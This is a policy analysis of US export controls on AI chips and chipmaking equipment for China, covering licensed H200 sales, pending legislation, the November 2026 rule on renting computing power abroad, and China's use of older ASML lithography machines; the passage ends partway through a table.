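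But Beijing controls which chips developers can buy, whatever they prefer. It has let in some H200s for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, while reserving inference for domestic suppliers. This gives Chinese AI companies some of the benefit of American chips and still guarantees customers for Huawei. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) describes Chinese chips as having already cornered the market. Lutnick's remark probably made Beijing more cautious, since few governments would choose a supplier that openly hopes to make them dependent.

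Huawei is short of memory and cannot meet demand, which also weakens the claim that sales to China take money from it. For now, an imported H200 mostly adds to China's computing power instead of replacing a Huawei chip. The argument would be stronger if Huawei had chips it could not sell, but China would then be much closer to self-reliance.

Permitted sales have not clearly shrunk the black market, although a company that can buy a chip legally has less reason to pay a smuggler. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (nearly $900,000) in mainland China, about three times its price a year earlier. If legal sales had met demand, that price should have fallen. Sellers asked over 20 million yuan for servers with Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow Nvidia to sell there.

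Beijing let in so few H200s that this is a weak test of what large legal sales would do. Such sales might well undercut the trade in smuggled H200s. But Blackwells were the favourites on the black market even during the H20 ban, and buyers who want them would still have only illegal sources.

*No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis analysis (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. If that figure includes cooling, it equals roughly 600,000 to 840,000 chips, depending on the model. The total shows that a big illegal market exists, but not whether permitted sales made it grow or shrink. Legal sales may also make smuggling harder to detect, because an H200 in a Chinese data centre is no longer by itself a sign that somebody broke the law.

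### The case against selling, and what happened

Opponents worry most about training. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would increase by half the computing power that Epoch AI estimated China had from legal imports and domestic production at the end of 2025. They would also nearly equal Epoch AI's median estimate for everything smuggled into China by then. If all ten approved companies used allowances of 100,000 chips, the total would reach 1 million. Most of this has not happened so far, more because of Beijing than because of the US conditions, and Chinese officials could let the chips in as early as next month.

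Inference is a second concern. A company with more chips can serve more users, run more AI agents at once and generate more data for training its next model. The H200's advantage over Chinese chips is smaller for inference, since its memory is only 20% faster than the 950DT's. Beijing prefers domestic chips for inference, which suggests that it considers them good enough, or at least wants customers to help improve them.

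The diplomatic damage is harder to measure. It is awkward for Washington to ask the Netherlands and Japan to give up sales of chipmaking machines to China while allowing Nvidia to sell there. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), a commentary from the British think tank Chatham House, argues that the reversals have made planning deeply uncertain for the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan. Chatham House doubts that chip controls can hold China back for long, so it objects to the inconsistency rather than the permission to sell. The commentary does not identify an ally that refused to tighten its own controls because of the H200, and the Dutch and Japanese governments had commercial reasons to resist long before December 2025.

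### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Officials made every decision about the H20 and H200 under powers Congress had already given them, and a later administration could reverse any of those decisions just as quickly. The AI OVERWATCH Act, introduced by Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, would limit that freedom. The version the committee approved in January 2026 would require officials to send Congress a certification 30 days before licensing AI chips for China and other countries of concern.

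The current version goes further, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. It has three main parts:

- a ban of at least 18 months on selling chips of Blackwell's level to China and other countries of concern
- a 30-day period in which Congress could block licences for other advanced chips
- limits on Chinese AI companies' remote use of advanced chips in foreign data centres

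The act would still let a president approve H200 sales unless Congress objected within 30 days. If Congress had to object by joint resolution, as it does for arms sales, the president could veto the resolution. Congress has never stopped an arms sale this way. Because of the 30-day period, though, officials would have to disclose and defend a sale before it went ahead.

An 18-month ban starting at the end of 2026 would last until mid-2028. By then Blackwell will be at least as old as the H200 was when Trump approved its sale, and its makers will probably argue that it too has become safe to sell. Congress would need to pass another law to extend the ban.

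The act is not yet law as of 6 December 2026. In July, the House added it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills 2026) reports that Nvidia and AMD then lobbied the White House to remove or weaken the chip provisions. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke 2026) records that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill by mid-October.

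On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the act and two other export control measures in the final bill. His was the last approval congressional leaders needed to add them. Both chambers still have to pass the final text, which McGuire expects by the end of the year, and the president has to sign it. Nvidia, with support from the White House, got a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, removed from the defence bill at this stage in 2025.

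## The November 2026 rule on rented computing power and five countries

A Chinese company that cannot buy Nvidia's best chips may still be able to rent them abroad. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips, according to the think tank Carnegie Endowment (2026). ByteDance, which owns TikTok, has been working with Aolani Cloud to install about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia, worth more than $2.5 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Online Citizen's *ByteDance deploying 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia* (2026). Renting on this scale needed no US licence until 19 November 2026, when an interim final rule took effect. The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil.

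### Why renting escaped the controls

US export law covers goods, software and technology that are exported, reexported or transferred. When engineers in Beijing log in to a server in Johor, the chip stays in Malaysia. BIS concluded in January 2009 that supplying computing capacity over a network was not subject to its regulations, and repeated this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wiley. BIS kept that position when it restricted chip sales in 2022, so a cloud company that could lawfully buy the chips could generally rent them to Chinese customers.

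The case for leaving it that way is that a rented chip stays outside Beijing's reach, its owner can cut off the customer, and the rent goes to companies that buy American hardware. But a customer that has trained a model on rented chips can copy it home in an afternoon and keep it after losing access to the chips.

### How much Chinese companies rent

Cloud companies do not publish how much computing power they rent to Chinese customers. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American ones and got no figures, so it estimated the amount with a simulation. The median result was 1,026,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. The simulation uses a range for each known cluster, such as one in Johor involving ByteDance and Oracle, then scales up the total to account for unreported deals.

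*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives an upper and a lower bound. About 20 million H100-equivalents were sold from 2022 to 2025. King subtracted sales to China and to companies that do not rent out chips, which left about 16 million. Subtracting the chips that leading US AI labs use left 11 million, and further deductions left an upper bound of about 9 million that anyone could rent. The lower bound of 670,000 comes from reported deals, and King thinks the true figure is probably close to it.

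A second ChinaTalk analysis estimated how much computing power Chinese companies would need to train and run their models. Its total was about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, the same as ChinaTalk's count of supply. Chips inside China account for about 1.8 million of that supply, and rented chips for about 1 million. The agreement is encouraging, but the second analysis involves a lot of guesswork, and it acknowledges that both totals could be wrong.

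Even King's lower bound is about as large as Epoch AI's median estimate for all chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Better information about a few sites could greatly change these estimates. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) estimates that one campus in Johor holds 584,000 H100-equivalents and lists their owner as unknown.

Chinese companies can probably use rented chips abroad for large training runs, although ChinaTalk doubts it because of the delay in sending data between China and other countries. During training, chips mostly exchange data with other chips in the same building, and the engineers can be anywhere. Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centres. Chinese restrictions on sending users' data abroad seem a more serious obstacle than the delay.

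### When a data centre needs a licence

The new rule still controls the chip rather than the rental contract. A company needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer an advanced chip, or a server containing one, if it knows that a data centre will use the chip to provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. Their subsidiaries count too. The rule applies to data centres in any foreign country, including close US allies.

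The rule can also apply to chips that never move. BIS defines an in-country transfer to include a change in an item's use or user within the same country. Suppose a Malaysian data centre installs 1,000 H100s for local banks and two years later rents them all to a company from Shenzhen. The data centre needs a licence because the use has changed. Morrison Foerster notes that the requirement applies even to an owner that had no part in the original export.

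Officials will review applications case by case, whereas a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary still faces a presumption of denial if it applies to buy the chips. Renting therefore remains easier than buying, at least under the rules as written.

The table shows how many chips reach the limit, using the TPP values given earlier.

| Chip | H100-equivalents per chip | Chips needed to reach 12 million TPP |
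|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 1.0 | about 760 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2.5 | about 300 |
| Nvidia B300 | 3.4 | about 220 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 8.9 | about 86 |

ByteDance's 36,000 B200s in Malaysia are about 120 times the limit, and Tencent's 15,000 in Japan are about 50 times. A customer within the limit could still train a model like DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3 on chips with the same arithmetic speed as the H100, so a customer with 760 H100s could repeat that run in about five months. That customer would have no chips left for experiments, though, and V3 is now far behind the best models.

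The rule adds up computing power across "linked data centers", which share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system, so operators cannot stay below the limit just by using several buildings. If a cloud company rents a Chinese customer 500 H100s at each of two linked sites, the total is 15.8 million TPP and the company needs a licence. It would not need one if the sites were separate, because each would count as 7.9 million.

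A manufacturer also cannot avoid the control by building the chip into a foreign product. Under the usual *de minimis* rule, a foreign product with only a small share of controlled American parts can fall outside US jurisdiction, but Morrison Foerster explains that this exemption does not apply when the seller knows of a prohibited use.

Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". Some shipments already in transit when the rule appeared have a 30-day grace period.

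Rushing to sign new rental contracts offered little benefit, because the grace period covers only data centres that were providing this much computing power before 19 November, three days after the government announced the rule. Existing customers, however, have a reason to use their chips as heavily as possible until February and then take their models home. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Chinese customers have reserved capacity in contracts of five to seven years, so many will lose years of expected use if the government does not grant the licences.

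The main exception is for commercial recommender systems, which choose what an online shop or social network shows each user, because BIS considers them a smaller security threat. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) names TikTok's local operations as a likely beneficiary. TikTok's owner is also one of China's leading AI developers, and the same chips can recommend videos and train language models. To rely on the exception safely, a cloud company would need to know what its customer's programs do, but in many contracts it promises not to look.

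### Licences for five countries

The other main part of the rule now requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil. The Bureau of Industry and Security says these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The requirement also covers transfers within each country, so a Malaysian company needs a licence to resell its servers to another company in Malaysia. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

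Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States do not need this licence if the exporter meets the reporting requirements. The reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). These buyers still have to follow the rule on renting to Chinese companies. The table shows how the two requirements combine when the chips are new and the Chinese customer is not using them for a recommender system.

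| Data centre and customer | Licence because of the country | Licence because of the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian owner in Johor, 1,000 H100s for local banks | Yes | No |
| American owner in Johor, 1,000 H100s for local banks | No, with monthly reports | No |
| American owner in Johor, 1,000 H100s for Alibaba | No, with monthly reports | Yes |
| Japanese owner in Osaka, 1,000 H100s for Alibaba | No | Yes |
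| Japanese owner in Osaka, 500 H100s for Alibaba | No | No, unless linked to other sites |

Garekar describes the result in Singapore as a two-tier market, in which local operators wait for licences while Amazon, Microsoft and Google do not. US officials can more easily investigate and punish American companies, which is a fair security reason for treating them differently. But Washington has also given its own companies a commercial advantage, which governments in the region will notice.

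### Reactions in Washington and Southeast Asia

John Moolenaar of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party welcomed the rule as closing "dangerous export control loopholes", according to the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the rule's text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan's publication, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". BIS officials will now have to interpret and enforce 132 pages that others drafted. The government issued the rule without prior notice or comment, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

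Malaysian data-centre stocks fell after the rule, with MN Holdings down by as much as 19% on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026). *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit (roughly $30 billion) of data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, and that projects relying on Chinese demand may now be at risk.

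Malaysia's first response was cooperative. Trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani said operators should comply (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). He planned to notify all 117 approved data-centre projects once Washington officially communicated its requirements (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, 2026). He also asked the United States to clarify the licensing rules and what they mean for data centres that serve third parties (The Star, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports*, 2026). A day later, The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reported calls for more guidance and support for companies.

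Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim took a harder line on 1 December. Malaysia accepts the rule for American companies but rejects limits on investors from other countries, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). Anwar cannot waive a US licence requirement, because it binds whoever ships or transfers the chip. Malaysia could decline to help enforce it, but BIS has threatened to impose import restrictions, stricter licensing and a lower export control status on countries that tolerate evasion.

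Singapore has concentrated on getting better terms. It defended its reputation as a "trusted international business hub" in a statement (Ang 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*) and said it did not condone companies using their links with Singapore to break other countries' laws. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, is seeking "trusted access" for legitimate businesses (Ng 2026, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*). Within two days of the announcement, Singapore and the United States had agreed to follow up on arrangements for such access (CNA 2026, *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements*).

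### Ways around the rule

Chinese companies would need about 1,350 separate data centres to replace ChinaTalk's 1 million H100-equivalents in lots just below the limit. Splitting all of the demand this way is hardly practical, and a large training run needs chips that work closely together. Answering users' questions is much easier to divide, because each request can go to a different site. A customer could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated companies and connect them with its own software. The sites might then count as linked, but the ten owners might not know about one another.

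The rule covers indirect access, so a Chinese company cannot lawfully get round it by renting through a Singaporean reseller. It could still deceive the data centre's owner by renting through a shell company, which would leave inspectors no shipment or warehouse to check. But the owner has better evidence about its customers than a server maker does, because it can see where users log in from, who pays and who asks for technical support. BIS expects "robust due diligence" on customers' ownership and control, and its definition of knowledge covers owners who avoid finding out. Chip exporters are further removed from the users and will probably rely on promises from the data centre.

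The rule does not appear to stop an American cloud company from buying Nvidia chips, installing them in Virginia and renting them to Alibaba, because nobody exports, reexports or transfers the chips abroad. This gap could be large. According to King's figures, American cloud companies own most of the world's rentable AI chips and have many of their data centres in the United States. US authorities can at least demand records from those companies.

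The November 2026 rule would not cover a data centre that used no American technology, but the foreign direct product rule puts almost every advanced chip made outside China under US jurisdiction. Huawei could supply data centres in Southeast Asia with chips made in China, but it currently cannot meet demand at home, so this gap will matter only if its output grows a lot.

### Licensing delays and the dispute over earlier deals

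Some companies may miss the 17 February deadline through no fault of their own, because they must have a licence by then, not just have applied for one. An executive order of 1995 gives US officials up to 90 days to settle an ordinary application, and longer if agencies take a disagreement to the president. A data centre that spent December checking its customers before it applied might not get an answer in time.

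The same officials also have to handle chip orders for the five countries. Some of Malaysia's 117 approved projects have American owners and will not need licences, but many others will need several as they expand. BIS can reduce the number of licences by covering a whole project with one, but it would then have less chance to notice when a data centre's customers change.

The rule's assertions about the legal status of earlier data-centre projects with Chinese users may end up in court. Morrison Foerster calls them "significant but contestable". Companies that rented openly can cite the BIS opinions of 2009 and 2014, and punishing them for relying on those opinions would be hard to justify.

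Officials have a better argument about clusters built for one Chinese company. If that company chose the chips, arranged the financing and was the only user, officials could argue that it was the real recipient of the exported hardware, and that the headquarters test therefore required a licence from the start. This could affect Megaspeed, given its reported financing from Alibaba. An ordinary cloud company with a few Chinese customers among hundreds faces much less risk.

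The February deadline also has a legal weakness. If a service continues unchanged, there is no new export or change in use, so it is not obvious what the owner would need a licence for. This may be why the threatened penalty is restrictions on future exports rather than fines. That would still be serious, because a data centre that cannot buy new chips will lose its customers within a few years.

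### What could change in 2027

BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 but has no deadline for answering them, and the rule stays in force in the meantime. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites to be important issues for companies. Companies have a reasonable complaint about the threshold, since a fixed limit allows fewer chips as each chip gets more powerful. One rack of 72 Rubins already provides about 10 million TPP, and a next-generation rack may exceed 12 million. BIS could raise the threshold every year or two, but Chinese customers could then rent more computing power without a licence.

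BIS could also clarify whether the rule counts each Chinese customer separately or adds together all those at a site. If it counts them separately, a data centre could serve 20 Chinese start-ups with 700 H100s each and need no licence. These changes would come too late for many existing services unless BIS made them in the four weeks between the end of the comment period and the February deadline. For Singapore, the most valuable change would be a faster route for companies that officials have already vetted.

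The Remote Access Security Act would give controls on rented computing power a firmer legal basis by adding remote access, meaning the use of a controlled item over a network from somewhere else, to the activities that BIS can regulate. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, but it does not appear to have become law.

The bill would let BIS regulate the rental itself, without having to show that a chip was transferred. That would largely settle whether existing services need licences, and it could let BIS cover Chinese customers of data centres in Virginia as well as Johor. A company facing a BIS fine would also find it harder to argue that Congress never gave the bureau power over cloud services. But the bill would not itself ban any rental. BIS would still have to write the rules, and a later administration could loosen them.

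## Older lithography machines and chip production in China

Chinese companies would have much less need for smuggled, licensed or rented foreign chips if Chinese factories could make enough good AI chips. SMIC already makes 7-nanometre chips for Huawei, although the Dutch government has barred ASML from selling extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines to China since 2019. It makes these chips with the previous generation of machines, which use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light and which ASML can still lawfully sell to most Chinese buyers.

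### How light limits the size of a circuit

A lithography machine shines light through a patterned plate called a mask, and lenses shrink the image onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. The factory develops the coating, etches the pattern into the wafer and starts again with the next layer. Light spreads as it passes through fine patterns, so lines that are too close together blur into one. The smallest feature a machine can print in a single exposure is roughly:

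smallest feature = k1 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The "feature" is half the distance from one line to the next. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. Immersion DUV machines put purified water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the numerical aperture above 1, the limit in air. The factor k1 depends on the masks, chemicals and lighting. Engineers can lower k1 with a lot of effort, but not below 0.25 for evenly spaced lines.

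| | Immersion DUV | EUV |
|---|---|---|
| Wavelength | 193 nm | 13.5 nm |
| Numerical aperture | 1.35 | 0.33 |
| Smallest feature if k1 is 0.3 | 43 nm | 12 nm |
| Smallest feature if k1 is 0.25 | 36 nm | 10 nm |

"7-nanometre" is the name of a generation of chips, whose wires are much wider than 7 nanometres. In TSMC's first 7-nanometre process, the closest wires were 40 nanometres apart from centre to centre, giving a feature size of half that, or 20 nanometres. An EUV machine can print features that small in one exposure, but an immersion machine cannot, however good the masks and chemicals are.

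### Printing a layer more than once

A factory can still make such wires on an immersion machine by splitting the pattern in two. It first prints every second wire, 80 nanometres apart, and etches them. Then it coats the wafer again and prints the remaining wires in the gaps.

The second exposure has to land almost exactly halfway between the lines from the first. If it is 5 nanometres off, a 20-nanometre gap shrinks to 15 on one side and grows to 25 on the other, and the wires may touch or interfere with each other. According to ChinaTalk, the tolerance is in single-digit nanometres, and the error nearly doubles when a wafer moves between different machines, as it has to in a busy factory.

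Another method avoids part of the alignment problem. The factory prints widely spaced lines, coats their sides with a thin film and removes the original lines, so that each one leaves two thin walls. Doing this twice turns one line into four. The thickness of the film sets the spacing. However, the method needs many more etching and deposition steps, and further exposures to cut the lines to length. The controls on American etching and deposition machines therefore make it harder to produce advanced chips without EUV.

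TSMC made its first 7-nanometre chips in 2018 without EUV, so these methods did not originate in China. TSMC later moved to EUV. SMIC, which was selling 7-nanometre chips by 2022, had to keep adding exposures.

### The cost in steps, yield and money

According to the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, a modern 7-nanometre chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps. About a dozen of its layers need two to four exposures each on an immersion machine. AEI estimates that Chinese factories use 1.5 to 2 times as much immersion-machine time per wafer as TSMC does with EUV.

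Every extra step can also add defects. This affects AI chips more than phone chips because their dies are larger and so more likely to contain a defect. The yield, or share of dies that work, is commonly approximated as e^(−defect density × die area). With 0.2 defects per square centimetre, a phone chip of 1 square centimetre has a yield of 82%, and an AI die of 6.5 square centimetres has a yield of 27%. If the extra steps double the number of defects, the phone chip's yield falls to 67% and the AI die's to 7%. Real yields are higher because designers can make many defective AI dies usable by switching off the faulty parts.

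SMIC does not publish its yields. AEI cites a trade-press estimate from March 2025 that SMIC's 5-nanometre process costs 40–50% more than TSMC's, with yields as low as 20%. If the extra cost applies to each wafer and the yields are 20% for SMIC and 60% for TSMC, a working SMIC chip costs more than four times as much as a working TSMC chip.

Huawei can probably afford such low yields. Suppose a 7-nanometre wafer costs $15,000 and holds 80 large dies. At a 20% yield, each of the 16 working dies costs about $940. Huawei's expected AI chip revenue for 2026, divided by Epoch AI's estimate of its output, comes to about $8,000 per chip. The bigger problem is lost output, because a factory with a 20% yield gets a third as many chips from the same machines as one with a 60% yield.

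SMIC is still improving its process. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a teardown of a Huawei phone chip made with SMIC's newest process, N+3. The chip's circuits are denser than before, but it is still in the 7-nanometre class and uses power much less efficiently than foreign rivals. McGuire told Congress in November 2025 that China's best factories had gone from two generations behind in 2019 to three.

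James (2026) reports in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* that SMIC had its first $3 billion quarter in 2026, with 93.7% of its capacity in use, and has raised its prices. Those figures cover the whole company, which mostly makes older chips, so they do not show that its 7-nanometre lines make money. Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024) judged in *Fab Whack-A-Mole* that China's advanced factories would not be viable without subsidies, though they needed little compared with what China has given to solar panels or electric cars.

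### Limits on named factories

The controls on EUV machines cover all of China and appear to have worked. Many controls on older machines apply only to particular factories or companies, and those have worked much less well.

According to *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, the Dutch government stopped sales of ASML's three best immersion machines, the NXT:2000i, 2050i and 2100i, to all of China in late 2023. The next model down, the NXT:1980i, remained off limits only to a set of advanced factories, although it too can make 7-nanometre chips. Chinese orders for the 1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. The buyers said the machines were for older kinds of chips.

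Once a machine is in China, it is hard to check what the buyer does with it. IAPS points out that American inspectors need permission from the Chinese authorities to visit a factory. Ball (2025), of the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, told a House subcommittee that buyers either stockpile such machines or divert them to more advanced production lines.

New companies can also take the place of listed ones. The House committee found that the American toolmaker Lam Research sold about $900 million less in 2024 than in 2023 to Chinese companies that were already under US restrictions. It sold about $2 billion more to companies that the United States did not restrict until later. The identity of those buyers did not trigger a licence requirement at the time, and the committee does not accuse Lam or any other toolmaker of breaking the law.

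A company on the Entity List can still get a licence. When BIS added SMIC to the list in December 2020, it set a presumption of denial only for equipment "uniquely required" for chips of 10 nanometres and below. One toolmaker applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC and its affiliates between 2021 and 2024. BIS approved 110 and refused 22, and most of the rest were pending or returned without a decision. The committee thinks the approved equipment was probably for older chips. But many machines work for both old and new chips, so the distinction gives limited protection.

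### Machines just below the threshold

BIS sorts immersion machines mainly by alignment error, meaning how far a second exposure on the same machine may land from the first. Machines with an error of 1.5 nanometres or less fall under the country-wide controls. Those with an error between 1.5 and 2.4 nanometres need a licence only if they are going to advanced factories. ASML specifies an error of about 1.4 nanometres for the 2000i and 1.6 for the 1980i, so the country-wide controls cover the 2000i but exclude the 1980i by about 0.1 nanometres.

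A less capable ASML machine, the NXT:1965i, may escape both limits. In April 2026, John Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on China, wrote to the Secretary of State about reports that ASML planned to ship it to China by the end of the year. He asked that the Dutch treat it at least as strictly as the more capable 1980i at every Chinese factory, according to the committee's *Moolenaar Urges U.S. Engagement with the Netherlands to Close Export Control Loopholes* (2026). A less accurate machine would make 7-nanometre chips with more defects, but a factory could use it for less demanding layers and free its better machines for the critical ones.

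### Parts, upgrades and servicing

Factories can upgrade lithography machines after buying them. *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines*, a Tom's Hardware article based on a Financial Times report, describes Chinese factories fitting new wafer stages, optical parts and sensors from secondary suppliers, with help from independent engineers. The stage moves the wafer under the light, so a better one can reduce alignment errors. A machine that was too inaccurate to fall under the stricter controls when ASML sold it may therefore become more accurate than those controls allow.

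In December 2024, BIS tried to limit upgrades to DUV machines by requiring licences for software that makes them better at repeated exposures. AEI reports that Chinese engineers have continued to build their own tools for this. Parts are easier to get than whole machines. McGuire writes that US allies restrict a component only if its maker designed it specially for a machine under country-wide control. Chinese toolmakers on the Entity List can therefore often replace an American pump or power unit with a Japanese one.

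Servicing is another gap in the controls. Since 2022, Americans have needed a licence to service equipment at advanced Chinese factories, and American companies withdrew their staff. Dutch and Japanese companies still send engineers, including to SMIC and Huawei sites, according to McGuire. CNAS's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025) reports that ASML's machines need maintenance from the company about every six months and can last 30 years with it. The paper predicts that a ban on servicing would significantly degrade China's machines within a year.

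That prediction may be too confident. SMIC's most advanced factory lost American servicing in 2022, yet McGuire reports that it has since expanded and improved its yields. He credits equipment and maintenance from allied countries. He may be right, since an American deposition machine is easier to replace or repair than an ASML scanner. But independent engineers who can upgrade a scanner can presumably do some of its maintenance too, and a factory can take parts from spare machines. A ban would probably reduce output steadily instead of shutting the factories down.

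### Bridges between factories

The US restricts exports to particular factories on the assumption that each one works separately. Patel and colleagues describe two SMIC buildings connected by a "wafer bridge", an automated overhead track that carries wafers from one to the other. BIS had listed one building, which worked on advanced chips. The other officially made only older chips and could import equipment that the first could not.

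With a bridge, SMIC can send a half-finished 7-nanometre wafer next door for one step and bring it back for the next, without moving a restricted machine. A supplier needs a licence if it knows about this or deliberately avoids finding out. A bridge is visible in satellite photographs, but people outside SMIC cannot easily track the wafers, and a supplier can point to the customer's written promise.

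The December 2024 rules were uneven too. According to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmakers fire back at government's chip sanctions against China*, Moolenaar complained that they tightly restricted SMIC Beijing, which makes chips of 28 nanometres and above, but let SMIC Shanghai, which has the company's leading production line, buy equipment for smaller, older wafers without restriction.

Huawei has built on the same idea. Pengjin High-Tech, an unlisted company that Patel and colleagues link to Huawei, was building a factory across the street from PXW, a listed maker of advanced chips. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei's network of factories would spend $7.3 billion on foreign equipment in 2024, which would make it the world's fourth-largest buyer. More than half of that equipment came from American companies.

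### Stockpiling

Chinese companies had time to stock up before each new restriction. McGuire reports that they bought 15–20 immersion machines a year from ASML in 2021 and 2022, and 90 in 2024. Their share of ASML's immersion sales rose from 26% in 2022 to 45% in 2023 and 70% in 2024.

ASML sold about 125 immersion machines worldwide in 2023, so China's share was about 56 machines. China's total for 2021 through 2024 comes to roughly 180. AEI writes of several hundred, and WinFuture's *Großeinkauf* (2026), a German news report from October, describes a hoard of hundreds. Either figure could be right if it includes purchases before 2021 and after 2024, or less advanced DUV machines.

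Stockpiled machines weaken any later ban on sales, because a machine that lasts 30 years can keep printing chips into the 2050s. ASML now expects China to provide about 20% of its sales in 2026, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. In 2024 the figure was more than a third. Some of the fall reflects higher demand elsewhere, and ASML still describes Chinese demand as strong.

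### Applied Materials and the route through South Korea

Exploiting the gaps described so far is mostly legal. In the best-documented case of unlawful tool exports, Applied Materials of California sent SMIC ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts electricity. The company shipped them from Massachusetts to its South Korean subsidiary, which assembled them and sent them on to China without a US licence.

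Applied Materials settled with the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) on 11 February 2026 for about $252 million, the legal maximum for shipments worth about $126 million. The bureau's announcement, *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026), describes the penalty as the second-highest BIS has imposed. The announcement does not name SMIC, but a summary by the law firm Fenwick, *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026), does and reports 56 shipments.

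BIS dates the shipments to 2021 and 2022. Tom's Hardware's *Applied Materials to pay $252 million BIS penalty* dates them from November 2020 to July 2022 and includes attempted exports. The earlier date may refer to equipment that left the United States before BIS listed SMIC in December 2020 and was shipped onward from Korea afterwards.

The legal dispute was over whether assembly in Korea had made the machines Korean. Customs authorities generally assign a product to the country where it was last substantially transformed. BIS refused to apply that test but did not set a clear one of its own, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Imposes Record Penalty on Applied Materials*. Other toolmakers with factories in Asia therefore know that final assembly abroad may not take a machine outside US law, but they do not know how much work abroad would be enough to do so.

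TrendForce reports that Applied Materials said it was pleased to have settled. The company agreed to audits of its compliance programme, and BIS says the employees and executives responsible have left.

The fine is large compared with the profit on these sales. Applied Materials keeps a little under half its revenue as gross profit, so it probably earned about $60 million on the shipments. A company with that margin loses money on average from unlawful sales only if its chance of paying the maximum fine is above about 24%, compared with 6% for a server maker with a 12% margin. Deterring toolmakers therefore requires a higher risk of being caught, though their machines are also much easier to trace than chips.

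US rules on machines made in Korea have become stricter since those shipments. The foreign direct product rules of December 2024 cover many of these machines when they are shipped to advanced Chinese factories, whatever their legal origin. The rules exempt 33 other countries, including Japan and the Netherlands.

### AEI's estimate of what the machines can make

In April 2026, AEI published *The Lithography Loophole*, a study of China's DUV machines by Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres. The study starts from ASML's worldwide sales of 129 immersion machines in 2024 and assigns 70% of them, about 90, to Chinese buyers. A typical model exposes at least 275 wafers an hour, which gives a theoretical maximum of 2.4 million exposures a year per machine. After allowing for repeated exposures, the study concludes that the 90 machines could support "several million" 7-nanometre wafers.

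The study forecasts in its key points that China's whole fleet will "almost certainly" be able to print millions of advanced dies in 2026. Its body gives a more specific figure, Huawei's target of 1.6 million.

The estimate of several million wafers looks high. Running without stopping, the 90 machines could in theory make 216 million exposures a year. That would be enough for 3 million wafers only if each wafer needed no more than 72 of these exposures, with other machines printing the coarser layers.

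The forecast for dies is much easier to defend, as a deliberately cautious calculation shows:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| 90 machines running at half their maximum | 108 million exposures a year |
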